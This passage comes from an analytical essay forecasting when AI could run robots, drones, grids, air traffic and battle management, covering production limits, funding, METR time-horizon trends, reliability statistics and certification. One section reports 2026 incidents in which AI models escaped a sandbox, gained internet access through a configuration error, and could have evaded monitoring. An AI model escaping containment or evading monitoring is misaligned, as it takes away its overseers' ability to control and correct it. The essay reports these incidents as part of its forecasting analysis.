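even if every other user of these gearboxes gave them up. Servo motors would allow about 4.5 million humanoids a year. Cameras, simple motion sensors and batteries are no obstacle, as the world makes about seven billion cameras annually and two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries.

If software able to coordinate ten million humanoids were ready at the end of 2027, and everybody wanted the robots immediately, building them could take more than five years. Denain and Rivière think output might be about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. If output grew by a steady percentage each year to reach 3 million, factories would have built about three million robots by the end of 2030. If output then stayed level, the other seven million would take until 2033. More aggressive expansion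 would shorten this (they find 5 to 10 million a year plausible), and so would robots that build robots, which they mostly set aside.

For a fleet of small drones, however, the software could easily be ready later than the hardware. Ukraine started with workshops and raised its output to over two million small attack drones a year. Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year achievable by the end of 2030 after a similar jump in demand.

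Much of this production depends on a few countries. One Chinese company, Unitree, has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more for a new plant in the West, although converting a car plant could take as little as six months. China also makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which most compact, powerful motors use. After China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, Ford had to stop a Chicago car plant for a week. The United States also depends on imports for most of its large transformers.

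Communications can depend on a single company. On 24 July 2025 the Starlink satellite network failed for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front. Software that directs thousands of vehicles over such a link needs a fallback for when the link fails.

### Earlier forecasts of limits

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Engineers have repeatedly predicted the end of this trend, known as "Moore's law". In one of the most careful calculations, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead worked out in 1972 how small a transistor could be before its insulation broke down. They estimated a limit of 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, a bold figure at the time. Nvidia's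 H100, released in 2022, has about 10 billion per square centimetre, about 100 times their upper estimate. Manufacturers had changed the transistor's materials and shape, which Hoeneisen and Mead had assumed would stay the same.

Some limits were real, such as heat, which stopped processor clock speeds from rising quickly after the mid-2000s. Manufacturers instead added more processors that work in parallel, which suited neural networks but helped much less with programs that must run one step at a time.

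The best-known forecast about electricity erred in the other direction, by exaggerating how much computers would need. In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. The article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), claimed that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, a group backed by the coal industry. He estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and expected the digital economy to use half. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, gives the timeframe as one decade in his August 2000 rebuttal from Berkeley Lab, while a press release from Berkeley Lab (2001) gives it as two.

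In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Koomey and his colleagues checked Mills's inputs one by one and replaced his assumptions with measured data where they could. This cut his total by about a factor of eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, a summary of the Berkeley work, puts all American office equipment, online or not, at about 2%. Koomey adds in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, although the economy grew faster.

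Most of Mills's error was in his starting point. Going from 8% to 50% is about a sixfold increase, and the same growth from 1% would have led to about 6%. In 2024 Epoch AI put the average draw of US data centres at about 20 GW out of 477 GW generated, or 4%. Today's estimates start from a better base, since Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits and believes its figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The Berkeley group also had a good base when it forecast in 1995 how much electricity office equipment in commercial buildings would use in 2000, and the later measurement came within 15% of its forecast. The group traced the difference to people leaving their computers and printers on at night.

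## Research funding and the date

Money can relieve many shortages of chips and electricity, at least for the company that pays most, and it funds the research that produces new methods. Some forecasters have therefore given a cost along with a date. An early example is *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948), from the Whirlwind computer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It estimated that military information systems built around computers would take 15 years to become operational, with research, development and trials costing $2 billion and production costing at least another $2 billion.

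The Whirlwind engineers' 1948 forecast was very accurate about the date. The US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE, a computer network that combined radar reports and guided fighters towards bombers, in 1958 and completed the network in the early 1960s. People still decided what to attack, so this was use with human approval. The forecast depended on funding that nobody had promised in 1948. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War did much to release that funding, and a forecaster who fully understood the engineering could still have failed to predict both events. The Whirlwind engineers later helped build SAGE, which gave them some control over whether their forecast came true.

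### Two dates for each weapon

In 1964, Gordon and Helmer tried to separate the effect of funding from that of engineering by asking RAND's weapons panel when each weapon would be ready under existing policy and when it would be ready under a crash programme. In the last round they asked for a single "absolute" date, so each member had to judge how likely a crash programme was. Ordered by absolute date, the automated tactical capability came 19th of the 32 weapons and ground-launched missile defence came 20th.

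For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. Members disagreed more about the absolute dates, with an interquartile range typically about 40% wider than for the dates under existing policy, because they had to predict a political decision as well as the engineering.

For a few weapons, the absolute date was later than the date under existing policy, which looks impossible. The members may have changed their minds between rounds, but Gordon and Helmer thought it more likely that the members had answered the earlier questions as if somebody had already decided to build the weapon. If so, even the "existing policy" dates were conditional on funding.

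The panel did not say how much a crash programme would cost, so nobody can check its estimate of the time saved. The billions later spent on the Strategic Defense Initiative did not produce an effective missile defence.

### What doubling a budget does

Economists often describe research with an equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply to AI:

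dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology, for example the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the research effort. The returns parameter λ determines how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress each year. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The parameter β reflects how much harder further improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

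If effort stays constant, the wait for a given level of technology is proportional to 1/E^λ. Doubling the budget, and keeping it doubled, therefore divides the wait by 2^λ. For a system that is 20 years away at the present budget:

- with λ = 1, the wait falls to 20/2 = 10 years;
- with λ = 0.5, it falls to 20/1.41, or about 14 years.

In the second case, the budget would have to quadruple to halve the wait. The RAND panel must have assumed either very large crash programmes or research with almost no diminishing returns.

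Doubling research spending moves the date less if spending was going to grow anyway. If spending already doubles every year, an extra doubling gives each year from now on the budget that the following year would have had, so the date moves by at most one year, whatever the value of λ. This is partly why a single large investment in AI now has less effect on dates than its size suggests.

### Harder ideas

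In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to sustain growth. They treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that, in an earlier version of the paper, research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

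If transistor density doubles every two years, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its research staff constant, and output had been proportional to staff (λ = 1), ten doublings would have taken about 40 years instead of 20. A forecaster who extends Moore's law in a straight line therefore also assumes that companies will keep increasing their research effort by about 7% a year.

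A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the method used for American research to China and Germany and found productivity falling there too.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions the use of exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes far more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the idea that researchers have become less capable. It matters less for forecasting dates, because forecasts based on computing power depend on the number of doublings that remain, and a planner needs to know how much research effort each one takes.

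When effort grows steadily, the equation settles into a simple rule:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

For chips, the ratio λ/β was about five, since density grew roughly five times as fast as research effort. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's algorithms, which means research inputs must grow slightly more than threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency to triple annually. The two ratios come from different kinds of data, but the difference is large. Chipmakers could sustain their trend for decades with modest annual increases in staff, but no company can triple its research inputs every year for that long.

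### The cuts in Britain after 1973

The same arithmetic implies that a cut in funding should delay the date, and the best-known example is British AI research in the 1970s. Edinburgh University was pressing the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, to buy a DEC-10, the computer that most American researchers in the field used, according to the overview in the *Lighthill 1973 Report* (Lighthill, 1973). The Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who specialised in fluid flow, to review AI research. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writes that the purpose was to help the Council decide which requests to support, and that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

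Lighthill approved of work on factory automation and of computer studies that helped psychology and neurology. He thought the research between the two, which he associated with building robots, had achieved little. Bushell, the Royal Society's modern records archivist, says in *Brain boxes* (2025) that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report.

But Bushell writes that even before the cuts, the Council worried that British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows from the archives that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report was less independent than it appeared. Lighthill's technical criticism still had some merit. For example, he argued that in automatic theorem proving, the number of combinations to search grew so quickly that it soon cancelled out the benefit of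 a faster computer.

The cuts could still have delayed later results. In 1982 two reviewers, Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer, recommended significantly upgrading the staff and facilities at Edinburgh, which suggests that the group there had too little of both. Lighthill wrote in a letter that year that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, because the university had reorganised the work. He was defending his own report, but he was right that money was not the only problem. Edinburgh's researchers had quarrelled over administration and access to computers before he wrote it. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill and moved in 1974 to Sussex, where he worked on computer vision algorithms that later contributed to image recognition.

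The cuts seem to have had little effect on when the most ambitious machines became possible. American laboratories had more money and the computer that Edinburgh wanted, yet they did not build general-purpose intelligent robots in the 1970s or 1980s either. AI researchers everywhere were working with computers that ran about one million instructions a second. Scientists could also continue their research abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, did much of his work on neural networks in the United States and Canada. Britain probably lost years of research because of the cuts, but they are weak evidence that a funding decision in one country can delay a technology everywhere.

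### When private spending slows

Public funders have much less influence over AI now. In the mid-2020s, DARPA had a budget of roughly $4 billion a year, and the National Science Foundation, which funds US university research, had roughly $9 billion. Only part of either budget went to AI. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI near $1 trillion a year. Much of that buys chips to serve customers, so the figure overstates private spending on research, but a government research council could no longer deprive the field of money as the British one did.

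A slowdown in company spending could have a much larger effect. Whitfill and colleagues modelled such a slowdown using measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's task time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the computing power that companies used for research also grew exponentially.

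In the model, companies use computing power both to train larger systems and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both uses grow in step with total computing power, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves that of the time horizon.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms hardly differ within a family, so most of the difference in performance should come from training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. The researchers do not consider results from two families decisive.

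OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing costs shows growth slowing from about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts that systems that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown in spending causes a longer delay for harder tasks because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years, and every 14 months after that. A goal eight doublings away would take 76 months instead of 56, a delay of 20 months. A goal 12 doublings away would take 132 months instead of 84, a delay of four years. If time horizons grow faster than the seven-month trend before spending slows, fewer doublings remain for the slow period and the delay is shorter.

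The model leaves out human researchers, but this makes little difference. With OpenAI's growing staff included, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns matter more, because if each increase in training compute helps less than the last, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. The results for the largest models show some sign of this.

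The most serious objection is that AI systems might take over the research. If they could improve algorithms quickly without more computing power for experiments, progress could speed up even while spending slowed. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen and say that their model holds only until it does. Their dates also depend on a company's spending plan, which the company can revise. The dates are for software tasks, and a system that can do a month of programming may still be unable to run a power grid.

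### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after safety incidents, not because it lacked money or chips. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

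That second pause has ended. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It had first tightened security and barred internet access.

If work restarts where it stopped, an 11-day pause delays a date by 11 days. The delay could be shorter, since suppliers continue to deliver chips and researchers can analyse earlier results in the meantime. It could also be longer, if the new restrictions slow down every later training run. But suppose they permanently cost a tenth of the company's computing power. If that power grows 2.5-fold a year, the company makes up the loss in

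log(1/0.9) / log(2.5) ≈ 0.115 years

or about six weeks. A loss of half would take nine months to make up. Pauses of this length therefore have a far smaller effect than the lasting slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled, unless they become so frequent that they reduce the growth rate itself.

The problems that led to the pauses may cause more delay than the pauses did. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its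 production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A grid operator or an air force would have good reason to demand such verification before letting a similar system act alone, and the time it took would count towards D, the delay for building, testing and permission.

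## Dates from measured performance, and the reliability they leave out

A forecaster can also measure what AI systems already do and extend the trend, without estimating how much computing power or money the next step needs. Several current forecasts are based on the best-known trend of this kind, METR's task time horizon. The trend is steep and fairly regular, but it describes software tasks that a system completes half the time, and running a power grid requires much higher reliability.

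### From 16 hours to a working month

METR pays professionals to attempt a suite of tasks and records how long they take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, counts 228 tasks in the public data. METR then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve for its chance of success:

S(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

L is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of L at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

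If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

so it reaches a target H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The wait depends heavily on d:

| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | d = 3.5 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
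| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 24 months | 28 months | 49 months |

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) derived the seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* from models released since 2019. They noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and they expected AI systems to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later METR update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

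The table starts at 16 hours because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with the task suite it used for most of 2026. It added this warning in May 2026, when it also added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours in that month, the horizon would reach one working month in July 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in May 2028 if it doubled every seven.

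The warning is necessary because a system that completes nearly all the longest tasks leaves few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of that length for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the length doubles every four months, a system that starts at 5 hours needs 20 months to reach a working month, and one that starts at 66 hours needs about five.

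The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between people. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The public data were not enough to determine whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would also distort the doubling time.

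Published projections don't always include these errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's time-horizon trend to a working month and a working year. It leaves out models above 16 hours and resamples the rest 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The range accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty.

### Work without an answer key

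METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, lists two further differences from ordinary work that matter especially for a coordinating system: the system doesn't have to deal with other agents, and its resources are barely limited.

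METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar growth in the other domains it examined. If the horizon for some part of grid operation were 100 times shorter than for software and grew equally fast, it would lag by 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years at a four-month doubling time and almost four years at seven months.

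AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to serve models to users. On these figures, the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI was no more than a few hours, though by then METR's suite could no longer measure the best systems.

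The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That gap would close in 20 months if the horizon on real work doubled every four months, but the essay reports much slower growth at OpenAI between June and October. Those four months are a short record from one company, and OpenAI changed its methods during the year, so the data are better evidence for the size of the gap than for how fast it will close.

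METR has responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. In one new task, AI systems designed tests for other AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success in much of the work of an operations room is more clear-cut than in these tasks, but less clear-cut than whether a program runs or crashes.

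### From 50% to 99.9%

Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

S(L) = (1/2)^(L/h)

A system with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task it completes with probability p is

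L_p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a 16-hour horizon and a success rate of 99.9%, this comes to 57,600 seconds × 0.00144, or about 83 seconds.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older suite. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter, so the model overestimates horizons at success rates above 50%.

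In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a parameter k, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

L_p = h × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

If k = 1, this is the old model. The AI systems had values of about 0.6, which means that they fail most often near the start, and a system that gets past the start tends to keep going. This improves the odds on very long tasks and worsens them on short ones. For a system with a 16-hour horizon, the two models give:

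| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

Even with k = 0.6, the prediction for Opus 4.5 at 80% is 44 minutes, well above the measured 27. Ord had expected the system's k to be unusually low and was puzzled when it turned out to be ordinary.

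Nobody has measured the bottom two rows. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, but a METR evaluation consists of about 1,000 attempts at tasks of every length. According to Ord, the model with k puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, although the two fit the data about equally well.

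METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. In that case, requiring higher reliability delays the forecast date by a fixed number of doublings. Going from 50% to 99.9% takes 9.4 doublings with a constant failure rate and 15.7 with k = 0.6. The delay is about three or five years at a four-month doubling time, and five and a half or nine years at seven months. A forecaster who gives the date of the 50% horizon as the date of a dependable system leaves out this delay, which would be longer still for aircraft and power grids, where regulators often want more than 99.9%.

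The curve can't show why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a system and half are hard, and that its failure rate on each kind never changes. It soon fails most of the hard ones, so the long tasks it completes are mostly easy, and its average failure rate appears to drop as it works. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's type can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, they are evidence against a constant or falling rate for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

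However the failure rate changes, failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an estimate that the horizon for succeeding on all four attempts is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding on a single attempt. It would be four times shorter if attempts were independent and failures occurred at Ord's constant rate.

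Failing consistently in the same situations makes a system more predictable but limits the value of a backup. If a controller fails at random in 1% of situations, two copies will fail together in 1 situation in 10,000, but if both copies fail in the same 1%, the second adds nothing.

Controlling a grid's generators is also closer to a short task repeated many times than to a long task in METR's sense. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A program that corrects the generators every four seconds makes about 7.9 million corrections a year, so a 99.9% success rate would leave about 7,900 bad ones. Most would do no harm, because the next reading reveals the error. But the bad corrections could be concentrated in the few minutes when the grid is already in trouble, and an average success rate would not show this.

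### Simulated grids, aircraft and battles

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019, come closer to testing coordination. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the competing programs train in a simulator because they learn by trial and error, which rules out training on a physical network. A program can steer power away from nearly full lines by changing how lines connect inside substations.

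The first grid had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), a program acted every five minutes over several simulated days, and the organisers judged the entries on ten secret scenarios. Programs scored more for leaving spare capacity on the lines and nothing if the network failed. Entries that used reinforcement learning did best. Ten scenarios are enough to rank competitors but provide little evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, a program that survived all ten could still fail in about a quarter of similar scenarios.

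In 2020 the grid grew to 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. In *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the competition's organisers call the results encouraging. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) objects that competitors often tailored their methods partly to a particular competition. Researchers still use the small grid as well. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests a program that plans ahead like the game-playing system AlphaZero on a grid with 14 substations. It uses 1,004 simulated periods of 28 days and holds back a tenth of them for evaluation. A standard grid makes methods easy to compare, but success on it is only a laboratory demonstration.

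A simulator that moves in five-minute steps also misses the fastest failures. The Iberian grid broke down in 24 seconds in 2025, less time than passes between two decisions in the simulator. That grid failed because its voltage rose, whereas the 2019 score rewarded spare capacity on power lines, so a winning program might have had no useful action to take.

Air traffic is easier to simulate in one respect, because aircraft follow well-understood physics. Homola's 2008 study of conflict resolution tripled the traffic, which is a good way to find out when people can no longer keep up. But extra aircraft don't necessarily produce new kinds of problems. The collision over the Potomac had much to do with a badly placed helicopter route, and a simulation that gave every aircraft a sensible route could triple the traffic without reproducing that collision.

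The US Air Force has run a series of battle management experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, in 2025, software helped air battle managers in Las Vegas. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that, according to the officer leading the project, the software greatly cut decision time and improved the decisions. The second ran for two weeks that summer at an unclassified site. Machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Henley (2025). In the third, in September, machines also generated courses of action. An account from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base describes this as exploring many options, only some of which are carried out.

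These figures come from the Air Force's own publicity and measure speed and quantity, not how many of the options would work. Options also take time to read. If a team that normally weighs three plans receives 90, reading them at 20 seconds each takes half an hour, far longer than the ten seconds the software needed. The team saves time only if it reads just the few plans the software ranks highest, which gives the ranking much of the authority that the commander formally keeps.

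An exercise at an unclassified site can't use secret data on how an opponent's weapons and jamming perform, and nobody in it dies if the software is wrong. It can show whether officers work faster with the software, but not how often the recommendations would be wrong against an enemy who had studied them.

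## Testing, integration and permission to act

In the Air Force's battle management experiments, officers still chose among the plans. Even if the software had passed every qualification test, somebody would have had to decide whether it could act without the officers. The time that decision takes is part of D in the formula from the first section. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines such delays in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and uses autonomous drones as his case study. The study relies heavily on interviews and individual programmes, so it is better evidence of why delays happen than of how long they usually last.

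### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successes that a system with failure rate p would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

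To show that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 trials with no failures, and to show that it is at most 1 in a million, about three million. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total, where p is the maximum failure rate.

For air traffic, the International Civil Aviation Organization uses a target of at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of separation in any one dimension, such as height. Counting each collision as one accident, the rule gives

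3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million flight hours

The United States handles roughly 16 million flights a year. If flights last two hours on average, all American traffic would have to fly for about 19 years without a collision to pass the test. A system that only just met the target would have an average of three collisions in that time and a 5% chance of passing. Even a system ten times safer than required would fail about a quarter of the time.

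Simulation is much faster. If a conflict arises once every 20 flight hours (an invented figure), 600 million hours contain 30 million conflicts, and a computer simulating 1,000 a second would finish in a little over eight hours. It is hard to show that the simulated conflicts resemble the real ones, including those nobody thought of. The evidence comes from real traffic and accumulates slowly.

Engineers can also divide the job between two safeguards. If the safeguards are independent and each misses 1 conflict in 10,000, both will miss the same conflict only once in 100 million. Testing each safeguard separately takes 30,000 trials, while testing the pair directly takes 300 million. Separate testing loses this advantage if both safeguards tend to fail in the same situations.

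In war, an opponent looks for cases where the system fails, so p can rise after testing. Steckler recalls that US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Updates cause a related problem, because tests of the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. THAAD, an American missile defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020.

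THAAD's contract dates from 1992, testing began in 1995, and the Army fielded the first system in 2008. The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to give it up five years later. Some of the time these programs took went into fixing faults rather than testing.

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to the office's budget. Testing will take longer if the requirements stay the same. If officials also relax the requirements, systems will reach units sooner but with more undiscovered faults.

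### Connecting old equipment

New control software has to work with equipment that was not designed for it, usually while that equipment is in use. GAO reported in 2024 that the Federal Aviation Administration had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable in 2023, for reasons such as missing spare parts. Even a program that resolved conflicts between aircraft perfectly would need reliable data from radars, radios and flight-plan computers of very different ages.

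The US Army had similar trouble when it paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, starting in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. The cockpit connection worked poorly, so using the drone added to the work of busy crews. Some units went to war without their Shadows. The Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler thinks this was partly because officers gained little by reporting that it wasn't working. His squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

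Using many machines at once creates problems that a test of one machine can't reveal. Hundreds of drones and jammers operate at the same time along the Ukrainian front, where units disrupt their own side's frequencies and sometimes shoot down friendly drones. Engineers also spend hours fitting rapidly changing AI software to aircraft built by different workshops.

### Certification and liability

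Regulators generally want to know why a system is safe as well as how often it has worked. Under aviation software standards, developers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, often billions of them, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement. Regulators therefore have to agree on another kind of evidence before they can certify such a system for a critical job.

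NERC's standards require the organisations that run the North American power grid to staff their real-time control posts with NERC-certified operators. A company that wanted to run a control room with software alone would have to get that rule changed, however good the software was.

Liability is easier to settle when a person made the decision. In December 2025 the US government accepted liability in court for the collision over the Potomac, admitting failures by the controller and the Army helicopter's crew. If software had given the instructions, the court might also have had to consider the liability of its supplier, the agency that approved it and whoever was supposed to supervise it.

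Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Armed forces can settle such questions with new rules, but they need to do so before delegating the attack.

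### Operators' trust

Operators can also refuse to use an officially approved system. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defence official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. The delay was reasonable if nobody knew how the new version would behave under attack.

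Warnings about rare events are especially hard to trust. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pairs of aircraft is heading for a conflict, and a program detects every conflict but raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the safe pairs. It will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Controllers will learn that most of its alarms are wrong, even though it classifies 99.9% of pairs correctly.

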